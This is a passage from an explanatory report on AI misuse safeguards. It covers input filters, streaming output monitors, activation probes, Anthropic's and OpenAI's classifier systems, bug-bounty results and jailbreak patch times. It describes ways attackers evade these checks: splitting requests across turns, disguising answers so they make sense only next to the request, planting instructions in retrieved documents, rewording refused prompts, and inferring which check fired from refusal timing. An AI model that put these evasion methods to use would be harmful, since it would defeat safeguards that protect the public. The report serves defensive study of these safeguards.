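A typical input filter takes less than a tenth of a second, which is fast enough even for the shortest attack Pillar Security recorded, at 4 seconds. It can block a request before the model writes any harmful text, so there is no output to retract or account to track down afterward. But it has to classify the request without seeing the model's answer.

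### From text to decision

The service first chooses whether to give the filter only the newest message or the whole conversation so far. Some systems also include background such as the user's past interactions, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If the filter is a language model, it needs instructions too. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard model that answers only "allow" or "block", and a fixed preamble makes up about 93% of the text it processes on each call.

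The filter then turns the text into a score. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, describe a method that is simple enough to follow by hand. They train an encoder, a model that converts text into a list of numbers, to place harmful and harmless examples far apart. They group the examples of each kind into clusters and record the centre of every cluster. For a new message, the filter measures the distance h to the nearest harmful centre and the distance b to the nearest harmless one:

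score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((h − b) ÷ T))

T controls how sharply the score changes with the difference between the two distances. With T at 0.1, a message at distance 0.2 from a harmful centre and 0.5 from a harmless one scores 0.95. A message halfway between the two centres scores 0.5.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.9, the service blocks the first message, and with 0.96 it lets the message through. Qiu and Li tried thresholds between 0.10 and 0.90 and kept the most accurate one. Accuracy gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, which makes sense for comparing methods but rarely suits a service.

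If the message passes the filter, the user notices nothing. If the filter flags it, the user may see a refusal or a notice that another model will answer, or the session may end.

### How long the check takes

Four recent papers report times for different kinds of guards. *Persona Guardrail* describes a production system, and *Reflex-Guard* (2026) pairs a small encoder with a simple classifier. *Protect* (2025) handles images as well as text. *RealGuard* (2026) includes, for comparison, models of three sizes that classify text directly.

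| Guard | Size or type | Typical time | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Guardrail* | A few billion active parameters | 19–25 ms (median) | Slowest 10% take at least 57–61 ms |
| *Reflex-Guard*, logistic regression version | Small encoder and simple classifier | 41 ms (median) | Slowest 1% take at least 326 ms |
| *Protect* | Text and image guard | 65 ms for text, 107 ms for images (median) | |
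| Direct classifiers in *RealGuard* | 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters | 29, 50 and 68 ms (mean) | |

The rows don't show which guard is fastest, because the papers used different set-ups. The times for *Persona Guardrail* also exclude delays from the network and the rest of the application.

Slow checks matter most for agents. If an agent makes 200 model calls in one task, and 1% of checks take a third of a second or more, it has an 87% chance of at least one such delay (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). In *RealGuard*, an audit explaining the guard's decision adds 218 to 245 ms, several times as long as a direct classification takes. *Protect* issues its label first, so the service can block the request without waiting for the explanation, which it can log later.

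A service can run the filter before generation, as *Protect* does, or alongside it. If the filter takes 65 ms and the model takes 500 ms to produce its first word, the user waits 565 ms when they run one after the other and 500 ms when they run together. Running them together wastes some computing on requests that the filter then blocks, and the service has to hold back the answer and any agent actions until the filter returns its decision. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI uses some classifiers that check the model's activations. These can't start until the model has begun to process the message, but they can still finish before the first word.

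### What the question doesn't reveal

Sometimes the harm isn't in the user's message. One of the datasets that Qiu and Li used labels pairs of questions and answers, and the same question can be safe with one answer and unsafe with another, so no filter that reads only the question can get both right. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that an attacker can also plant instructions in a document that an agent retrieves, even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The filter can catch those instructions only if the service also gives it the document.

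Wording can also hide intent, especially from a filter model much smaller than the one it protects. Some filters look for statistical oddities instead of trying to understand the text. That works on automated attacks that produce near-gibberish. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried such a filter on publicly available jailbreaks written in fluent language, and it caught none in 3,000 test records. Another defence, which randomly altered characters in the message, made the attacks succeed more often.

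A filter can also do badly on text unlike its training data. Qiu and Li trained and tested their filter on four collections of text. On text from the same collection as its training data, the filter missed an average of 11% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones. On text from a different collection, the averages rose to 26% and 33%. A filter's published error rates may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on a service with different users.

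OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 monitoring system, mentioned earlier, give some idea of how often misuse can be detected from the prompt alone. The prompt check caught 87.7% of high-risk biology cases and 74.9% of cyber misuse cases, while the output check caught 89.7% and 79.8%. The overall rates were higher, at 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cyber, so a flag from either check probably counted as a catch. If both checks covered the same cases and missed them independently, together they would have caught 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cyber. The actual cyber rate is less than one percentage point above the output check's rate, which suggests that the two checks mostly miss the same cases. The prompt check is still useful because it can act before the model answers.

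### One message or the whole conversation

An attacker can spread a request over several messages, none of which looks harmful. Qiu and Li tested their filter on multi-message conversations. When it read each user message separately, it missed 6.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 51% of the harmless conversations. When it read all the user's messages so far, it missed 4.2% and wrongly flagged 22%, so the added context mainly reduced false alarms.

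The false alarm rates are so high partly because a single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. On complete requests, the same filter wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. If it made that error independently on each message, it would flag about half of all harmless six-message conversations (1 − 0.89⁶). Almost half of the harmless conversations also contained harmful or toxic vocabulary by design, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms. Qiu and Li's comparison classifier flagged every conversation, so it caught every attack but could not distinguish attacks from harmless conversations.

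*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The researchers, who work for the security company Zscaler, trained a filter specifically on conversations. In a test on 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model that read only the last four turns, caught 36.2% and wrongly flagged 3.4%.

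Seeing the full conversation explains only part of the difference. The same Llama model did hardly better when it had the full conversation, catching 37.0% when asked to judge it from three angles and go by the majority. A fairer comparison is a version of Hu and colleagues' own filter that had the same conversations but simply averaged the turns. It caught only 75.6%, with a false positive rate of 4.6%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training a filter to recognise how turns relate to each other, for instance when a user returns to a subject that the model has already refused. The test used many of the same attack strategies as the training data, so a new strategy might get through more often.

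Reading the history takes more computation as a conversation grows. If every turn adds 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), a filter that rereads everything each time processes 16,500 tokens over ten turns, compared with 3,000 if it reads only the new turn. Computation can grow even faster than the token count, because a standard model compares every token with every other. For 24 turns of 256 tokens each, that is about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Hu and colleagues reduce this to about 1.6 million by encoding each turn separately, then use a small second network to relate the turns. However, they keep only the latest 24 turns, and the longest conversation in their test had 102.

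Another way to reduce a filter's computation is to shorten the text it reads. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) cut conversations from about 3,000 tokens to about 175 by keeping only the user's messages and arranging them as a list. After training on bulleted lists, one guard model caught 93.8% of attacks, compared with 54.9% from full conversations. With numbered lists, it caught 33.6%. A second guard model fell from 75.1% on full conversations to at most 24.5% on the shortened ones. These results are hard to rely on because they depend so heavily on the list's layout. They also cover only attacks, so they don't measure how often the guards would flag harmless conversations.

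### The turn at which the alarm comes

A test may count an attack as detected even if the alarm comes after the harmful answer. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measure the timing directly:

lead = turn of the first harmful answer − turn of the first alarm

With a lead of 0, the filter flags the message that would have produced the harmful answer, which is in time if the service can still block it. A negative lead is too late. Five guards that judged each turn separately had average leads between −0.89 and −0.07 turns. *SafeDream*, which follows the conversation as it develops, averaged between 1.06 and 1.20 turns. It also falsely flagged fewer harmless conversations, 6.6 to 8.0% compared with 11.5 to 23.8% for the other guards.

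*SafeDream* adds up weak signs of risk over several turns:

evidence now = previous evidence + risk of this turn − usual risk (or zero, if the result is negative)

Suppose the alarm is set at 4 and each turn of an attack is 1.5 above the usual risk. No single turn would trigger the alarm, but the running total reaches 4.5 on the third turn. In a harmless conversation, one odd message raises the total to 1.5 and the following messages bring it back down. If the total gets close to 4, the system simulates a few turns of both an attack and a harmless conversation, and raises the alarm early if the two turn out very differently.

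Earlier warnings come with more false positives. When Yan and colleagues removed the adding-up step, the average lead on their main test rose from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, but the false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Removing the simulation cut the lead to 0.53 turns.

A positive average lead can also include late alarms. If a filter catches half of all attacks three turns early and the other half one turn late, its average lead is one turn, but half of the attackers get their answer. *SafeDream* missed about one attack in nine on the main test. It also needs the activations of a language model, here a fairly small one with 7 billion parameters, so it is more than a simple text check.

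Adding up evidence across turns works only if individual turns contain some evidence of an attack. Pratap and colleagues kept the same kind of running total of per-turn scores and caught only 12.1% of successful jailbreaks. They attribute the misses to requests split so finely that the scores don't build up.

### Ten million messages a day

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, which limits how strict a filter can be. Suppose a service receives 10 million messages a day, 100 of them attacks. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.5%, far better than most of the rates above.

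| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999,900 | about 50,000 |

About one flag in 530 is an attack. At one minute per flag, the service would need more than 100 reviewers working eight hours a day. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 for half of the flags to be attacks.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because attacks make up so much of the data. About 42% of the conversations in the test by Hu and colleagues were jailbreaks, and 95.9% of the filter's flags were correct. If only one conversation in 100,000 were a jailbreak, the same filter would raise about 3,000 false alarms for each jailbreak it caught.

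As the filter gets stricter, it soon blocks many more harmless messages for each extra attack it stops. Suppose a lower threshold raised detection in the example from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. Each day, the service would stop four more attacks and block another 150,000 harmless messages. It might accept that for requests for help with biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic, but probably not for requests for rude jokes.

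### Second checks and weaker models

The service can send flagged messages to a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them outright. In the example, this second check would handle only 0.5% of the traffic. If it kept 95% of the real attacks and cleared 90% of the false alarms, about 90 attacks and 5,000 harmless messages would still be flagged. Clearing 90% may be optimistic, because the harmless messages that the first check flags are likely to be hard to classify.

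OpenAI's filter for GPT-5.6 has two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policy decides whether to block it. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because the user never sees them. But an attack that the first stage misses may never reach the second.

The service can also offer a weaker model when it blocks a request. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Requests blocked on Anthropic's Fable 5 go to an older model, as described earlier. In the example, 50,000 people a day would then get a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes a strict threshold easier to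 justify. But attackers can use the weaker model too, so offering it is safe only if it can't provide the dangerous help or has safeguards good enough for what it can do.

### What a refusal gives away

An immediate refusal lets the attacker change the message and try again. Both people and automated methods such as PAIR do this. In almost a tenth of the jailbreaks in Hu and colleagues' training data (4,657 conversations), the attacker kept rewording a refused request until the model complied.

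An attacker can see that an attempt failed, but the service can hide which check blocked it. An attacker who knows which check it was can work on that check alone, which cut the search from about 1,000 attempts to 30 in the earlier example with three checks. OpenAI doesn't show ordinary users its classifiers' labels, but timing can reveal some of the same information. A refusal after 50 ms almost certainly came from an input filter, whereas one that interrupts the third sentence came from an output monitor.

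Delaying refusals would slow the attacker's search. If every refusal took an extra minute, a search with 420 failed attempts would take seven hours longer, but only 21 minutes longer if the attacker divided it among 20 accounts. The attacker could also tell from the delay that a message had been flagged, unless every message were delayed, which would make all users wait.

Vague refusals also cause problems, mostly for people who have done nothing wrong. In the example, the filter refuses more than 500 harmless messages for every attack. The people who sent them need to know that a filter stopped them, and whether they can rephrase the question or apply for wider access.

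A service could go further and silently switch to a weaker model. An attacker might mistake the poor answer for the best available and give up. But a security engineer who asked for a code review might also trust the answer and leave a serious flaw in place. An immediate, general notice that doesn't reveal the score or which check triggered it seems a better compromise. The attacker still learns that the attempt failed, but each rewording adds to a pattern that a filter covering the whole conversation can learn to recognise.

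## What can an output monitor stop while the answer is being written?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, computing each one from the conversation and everything it has written so far. At 80 tokens a second, an answer of 800 tokens (about 600 words) takes 10 seconds. During that time, an output monitor can read the answer itself, which input filters don't check.

### Three ways to time the check

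The most cautious design checks the whole answer before the user sees any of it. F5's *Streaming support*, the documentation for a commercial security gateway, says the gateway does this even when the application asks for a streamed answer.

A second design shows the text immediately, checks it in parallel and cuts the answer off if the monitor detects harmful content. In 2023, Microsoft offered this kind of filtering and warned that the delay in flagging content could let through harmful passages that its normal filter would have stopped. It therefore limited the feature to approved customers.

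The third design holds back a short stretch of text, checks it and releases it while the model writes the next stretch. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default on Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives the default interval between checks as 50 characters, or roughly a dozen tokens of English. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which covers a tool that connects other models to Amazon's checks, uses a buffer of 50 tokens as its example. Smaller buffers allow quicker rejection but need more checks. Kong's tool inspects only the input by default, so it doesn't monitor output unless the operator changes the settings.

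### What escapes before the cut

If the service shows text immediately, the most that can escape before the first check catches a harmful passage is:

leaked tokens = tokens between checks + (tokens per second × seconds per check)

Suppose the model writes 80 tokens a second, and the monitor runs a check every 50 tokens that takes 0.3 seconds. In the worst case, the harmful passage starts just after one check has begun. The model writes 50 tokens before the next check starts and another 24 before it finishes, so the user sees 74 tokens of the passage.

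Holding the text back prevents this leak. The first 50 tokens take 0.6 seconds to write and 0.3 seconds to check, so the first words appear about 0.9 seconds late. After that, the text appears at its normal speed because each check finishes before the next 50 tokens are ready.

The balance changes with the model's speed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced a version for selected customers that writes up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips.

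| Design | Harmful tokens shown at 80 a second | Extra wait at 80 a second | Harmful tokens shown at 750 a second | Extra wait at 750 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the full 800-token answer | 0 | 10.3 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Stream and cut off | up to 74 | none | up to 275 | none |
| Hold back 50 tokens | 0 | 0.9 s | 0 | 0.4 s |

With a faster model, more text reaches the user during each check, but holding text back causes less delay. At 750 tokens a second, the service would have to run four or five checks at once to keep up, and even checking the full answer before showing it would delay the user by little more than a second.

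Seventy-four tokens is about 55 words, enough for a password or the name of an ingredient but not for a long procedure. Leaks of this size can still matter if an attacker collects them over many requests. In one of Anthropic's tests, described below, a software error let testers receive up to 128 tokens (1.6 seconds of writing at 80 tokens a second) after the monitor had flagged an answer. One tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to the error. Deleting the text from the screen afterwards doesn't help much, because a program may already have saved it.

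The table's figures are for a monitor that detects the harm at the first opportunity. If the harm becomes clear only after 150 tokens, a 50-token buffer will already have released the first 100.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced Constitutional Classifiers, trained an input filter and a streaming output monitor to protect Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that are permitted, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote questions across the whole list, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers made more examples by translating and rewording these and applying known jailbreak styles. They also had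 a model write new attacks, and added harmless material so that the classifiers would learn what not to block. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

At every token, the output monitor estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, the researchers compare each estimate with whether the complete answer is harmful, so an early estimate that disagrees counts as an error. Later in training, they gradually replace the current estimate with the highest one so far, because a service can't undo its decision to stop an answer. In use, the service stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

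Anthropic then invited 405 people to break a prototype, and about 183 of them were active. They tried to get it to answer ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports showed all ten questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, although nine showed more than six. No report showed more than five answers that matched the unguarded model's detail.

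The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests on Claude.ai, too many for a paid product, and that strictness probably explains part of its success. A later version, built on a smaller model and focused on chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. But the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so they don't show how long the later version would have withstood human attackers.

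In the same paper, researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts. A model with trained refusals alone gave harmful answers to 14% of them. Adding an input filter cut this to 2%, and adding the output monitor as well cut it to 0.5%.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty against the first-generation classifiers. Sharma and colleagues report none, so Anthropic may be referring to a later contest.

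### Judging the question and the answer together

If the museum's chatbot replies "the blue teapot", a monitor that reads only the reply can't detect that the chatbot has given away the answer to question 12. Anthropic's first output monitor had the same problem, since it never saw the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that testers exploited this by getting the model to disguise its answers so that they made sense only alongside the request. Other testers got past the input filter by scattering a request through harmless-looking material.

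The researchers replaced the input filter with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the answer alongside it, in batches of tokens, as the model writes. A scattered request often becomes recognisable in the answer, because the model has to put the pieces together to respond. Using a larger model to read every answer made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run.

To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front, as OpenAI does in its two-stage filter. This first stage costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on about 10% of the traffic. Together, the two stages therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second stage on everything.

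### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe takes even less compute. For each token, the protected model computes a long list of activations, and the probe multiplies each one by a fixed weight learned in training and adds up the results. A high total means the exchange looks harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra work is the multiplying and adding. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates this extra work at about 377,000 operations per token. Running the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe also adds little delay, because it does so little extra work and doesn't have to wait for a chunk of text to fill up.

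Scoring every token risks false alarms, because one odd token can stop a harmless answer. Anthropic's researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens in training and use a similar running average in deployment. Suppose a positive score means harm and ordinary tokens score −2. One token at +10 leaves the 16-token average at −1.25, and the answer continues. If the model starts a harmful passage in which every token scores +2, the average turns positive after nine tokens, or about a tenth of a second at 80 tokens a second.

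Some harmful answers begin innocently. If training counted every token of such an answer as equally harmful, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. The researchers gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final output. The recorded attacks are weak evidence for this, because attackers who knew about the probe might have tried different attacks.

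Researchers outside Anthropic have also found probes useful for initial screening. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested them on conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On average, the probes scored a high-stakes conversation above an ordinary one more than 91% of the time, about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. That is good enough to choose conversations for closer review, but far too weak to block answers in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare.

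### What the successor gained

Anthropic's production system runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. For those exchanges, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The earlier cascade cost 43 cents for every dollar of full checking. By the same calculation, the production system costs about 5.5 cents, because its first stage is nearly free and only 5.5% of traffic goes to the second. That accounts for the eightfold saving the researchers report.

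Testers attacked each version in the eight-question test described earlier. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that succeeded on more than five of the questions.

| System | Cost of safeguards (first generation = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
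| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Four of the attacks on the first generation got answers to all eight questions. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on these. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme managed this against the cascade, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers found no universal jailbreak of the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

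*Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the production system as the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. If it were only as hard to break as the exchange classifier, testers would still find at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts almost half the time. Even the first generation, with four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, would get through 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak about a third of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Luck alone would produce a gap that large between them and the first generation only about one time in twenty, so the newer designs are probably better, but the counts are too small to rank them against each other.

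The cost saving is much clearer. If the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, 3.5% of that is an added 0.8%, close to the 1% Anthropic gives for its Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, which used a different sample of traffic and list of forbidden content. The new system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the first-generation system in the table, but higher than those of the two intermediate designs.

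### How GPT-5.6 pauses an answer

The activation classifiers that OpenAI uses for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra can also interrupt an answer. According to OpenAI, if the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the service stops showing new text while a separate check reads the conversation. If the check confirms the harm, the service blocks the answer; otherwise, it resumes showing text. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It reserves the pause for higher-risk uses. Luna, the cheapest of the three models, relies on the two-stage filter that all three share.

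Because the user sees nothing new during the pause, a slow second check no longer adds to the leak. If the check takes three seconds and the model writes 80 tokens a second, a service that kept streaming would show another 240 tokens. A service that pauses shows only what the model wrote before the first alarm, perhaps nine tokens of harmful text if the classifier reacts as fast as the probe in the earlier example. Only people whose answers raise an alarm have to wait. If 5.5% of answers paused for three seconds, the average delay across all answers would be less than 0.2 seconds, but most of the people waiting would be doing legitimate work. OpenAI warned early users to expect such delays, particularly in areas where attack and defence look alike at first.

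OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. The increase more likely comes from blocking a much wider range of requests, including many that could serve either an attacker or a defender, than from catching ten times as large a share of attacks. That would be possible only if the earlier safeguards caught a tenth of attacks or less. The new system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases in the tests described earlier, and OpenAI reports that its reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the approach conservative and connects it with friction for harmless users.

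Suppose a service gets 1,000 ambiguous requests a day, ten of them from attackers. If it goes from blocking 50 of these requests to blocking 500, it blocks ten times as much potentially harmful activity, but it may stop only nine attackers instead of six. A tenfold rise in blocking is therefore weak evidence of how much longer a jailbreak takes to find. Outside experts kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours.

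### How early a streaming guard can tell

A streaming guard can check the question and the answer so far, but as *FreoStream* (2026) points out, it can't check tokens the model hasn't written yet. "Remove the cover and disconnect the" might come from instructions for repairing a toaster or for disabling a burglar alarm. A guard that stops the answer there will block many harmless repair instructions. Guards published in 2025 and 2026 handle this in several ways.

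A monitor can wait for more evidence before stopping an answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes one that can stop at the first harmful token or wait until it has counted k of them. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers if it stopped at the first flag, but only about 0.5% if it waited for the second. If it recognises half of all harmful tokens, the second flag would come after four harmful tokens on average, instead of two for the first. Real errors cluster around particular subjects, so the gain would be smaller, but waiting a few tokens can still save many good answers.

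*SentGuard* (2026) checks each complete sentence and releases it only if it passes, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. At 80 tokens a second, a model writes a 20-word sentence in about a third of a second, so the wait is similar to that for a short buffer. Reasoning-heavy answers are still hard to check because evidence of harm may build up slowly over many sentences.

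A guard can also try to predict where the answer is going. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates how harmful the likely continuations are. Its developers report that it intervened on time more often, and missed fewer unsafe answers, than a comparable guard that looked for the point where harm begins. But if three out of ten likely continuations are harmful, stopping at that point also prevents seven harmless ones.

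Results on how early a guard reacts depend heavily on the test data. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a small guard with 0.8 billion parameters, reports that nearly every harmful answer in typical collections is harmful from its first token. A guard can score well on such data by judging the question and ignoring the answer, as an input filter does. It would appear to detect harm almost instantly, but on a live service it might cut off a safe answer to an alarming question. A better test would include answers that start harmlessly and become harmful later, and pairs of harmful and harmless answers on the same subject.

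*Kelp* (2025) trains its guard on the opposite assumption. Its data has one label per answer, so the training encourages low scores for the first tokens of every answer and the correct score for the last ones. This should discourage false alarms in the opening words, but it may also make the guard slower to react when the model gives harmful help from the start. If the HaloGuard developers are right, most of the available examples fit this pattern.

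Newer guards increasingly share the structure of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. *PGuard* (2026), which covers images as well as text, scores each token in the same pass that the model uses to predict the next one. It can then send flagged content to a slower guard that reasons about it. This method needs the model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use it. A company that uses a model through another firm's API has to use a guard that reads text.

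### Holding an agent's tool call

An agent acts through tool calls, which are instructions to run a program, open a web page or send a message. A partly written call does nothing, so the service can let the model finish the call, check all of it and release it only if it passes. This gives the monitor the advantage of the most cautious design without making users wait at an empty screen. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* describes guardrails for agents, still in preview, that can scan at four points in an agent's work.

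The delays add up over a long task. Suppose that each of the 200 ten-second steps in the earlier 33-minute task is a tool call.

| Check before each tool call | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier taking 0.3 s | 1 min | 3% |
| The same, with 5.5% of calls going on to a 5 s review | about 2 min | 6% |
| 5 s review of every call | 17 min | 50% |
| Human approval taking 2 min | 6 h 40 min | 1,200% |

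Automatic checks add an acceptable delay here, especially if the slow check runs only on suspicious calls. Having a person approve every call would defeat the purpose of using an agent. A service could save more time by holding only calls that are hard to reverse, such as sending data to another computer or deleting files. But this would miss some attacks, because a call that opens a web page can bring back a document with hidden instructions or send out private data in the page's address.

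False alarms also add up over a long task. If the check on each call had a false positive rate of 0.05%, about 9.5% of harmless 200-call tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. Stopping an agent at call 180 may waste half an hour's work, so it matters whether the service ends the whole task or refuses one call and lets the agent try something else.

Holding a tool call stops the action, but it doesn't necessarily keep the content secret. If the service streams the command as the model writes it, an attacker who wants the exploit code can copy it from the screen and run it by hand. To prevent this, the service has to buffer the call as it would any other answer.

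### Harmless parts and clever disguises

Even a monitor that checks every word in time can't stop help that looks harmless. A visitor to the museum could ask which rooms contain teapots, which contain blue objects and which are near the stairs, then work out the answer to question 12 on paper. The chatbot ought to answer all three questions. A monitor could block the visitor only by refusing those questions from everyone or by detecting the pattern across the three questions.

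In Sharma and colleagues' test, some testers tried to split harmful tasks into innocuous-looking parts, and none achieved a universal jailbreak that way. But the test graded a chatbot's answers to preset questions. It wasn't designed to measure what someone could assemble outside the chat, perhaps from several companies' models. Checks across conversations, like OpenAI's, cover only the service of the company that runs them.

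Monitors also tend to be smaller than the models they check, since running a second model of the same size on every answer would be very expensive. In the 2025 study, classifiers became consistently more robust as they got larger, so using a smaller monitor to save money gives up some protection. As with input filters, a disguise the protected model can follow may get past a weaker monitor.

Such disguises have so far made the protected model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, one attack of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. An attacker who can't check the answers would therefore get a lot of bad advice. The researchers are not much reassured by this, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less. A more capable model may also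 lose less accuracy when it disguises its answers, though the test covered only one model.

Probes are a partial solution, because they use what the larger model has computed about the text instead of a smaller model's analysis of it. But Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks and found that those trained on short texts failed on long ones, which agents routinely produce. Training on long texts took more than ten times the resources for similar results.

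## How quickly can a known jailbreak be closed?

Filters and monitors will miss some jailbreaks, so a developer also needs to be able to close one after somebody finds it. A fix could take an afternoon or several weeks, and little published evidence shows which is typical. Gleave wants an independent body to publish how long each model's fixes take, because policymakers and the public can't see how quickly companies respond.

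### From a report to a fix

Patch time starts only after a jailbreak has been discovered and reported, but attackers can use it before then. OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, but doesn't say how long this takes. The times below are therefore rough estimates for a developer that already runs a separate filter alongside its model.

| Step | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
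|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Minutes, if a monitor flags the attack | Months, or never |
| Report reaches the right team | Minutes | Days, or never |
| Reproduction | Minutes | Days, if the jailbreak rarely works or needs a long task |
| Severity rating | Under an hour | Days, if experts must compare the answers with what other tools provide |
| New rule or training data | Minutes for a rule, hours for a retrained filter | Weeks, if the model itself needs retraining |
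| Testing for false positives | About an hour | Days, if the first version blocks too much |
| Deployment | Under an hour | Days, if the developer releases the change in stages |

Reproducing a jailbreak can be slow because the same jailbreak doesn't always work twice. If it succeeds once in twenty tries on average, the developer needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work. Those tries take about ten minutes if each lasts ten seconds, but more than 32 hours if each is a 33-minute agent task and the developer runs them one at a time.

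Changing a written rule is usually the quickest fix. For agents that operate a computer, OpenAI's policy on when to ask the user for confirmation is in the system message, which the model receives along with the task. OpenAI lists being able to update the policy quickly as one benefit of this approach. But a written rule helps only if the model follows it, and a jailbreak may stop it from doing so.

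Testing for false positives needs many harmless messages but not much time. Suppose the old filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them and the new one flags 0.1%. In a test on 50,000 messages, the old filter would flag about 25 and the new one about 50, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. At 65 ms per check, one copy of the filter would finish the test in less than an hour. If the new filter does worse, the developer has to adjust it and test it again.

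Waiting for someone to read the report can take longer than any of this. If a team works from nine to five on weekdays, a report that arrives at a random time waits 15 hours on average, and up to 64 hours over a weekend. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. This should nearly eliminate the wait for someone to read a report, but one that arrives on Friday night may still wait for the engineers who can retrain the filter.

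### Training a filter from one example

By late 2024, people had publicly broken many new defences within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers focus on reacting quickly to new jailbreaks instead of trying to build a filter that stops them all.

Their method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model summarises the attack's strategy, then writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 of these variants for each of six strategies, added harmless messages, and retrained an input filter with 8 billion parameters on the mixture. They then set the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. The filter protected GPT-4o and two small open-weight models in turn.

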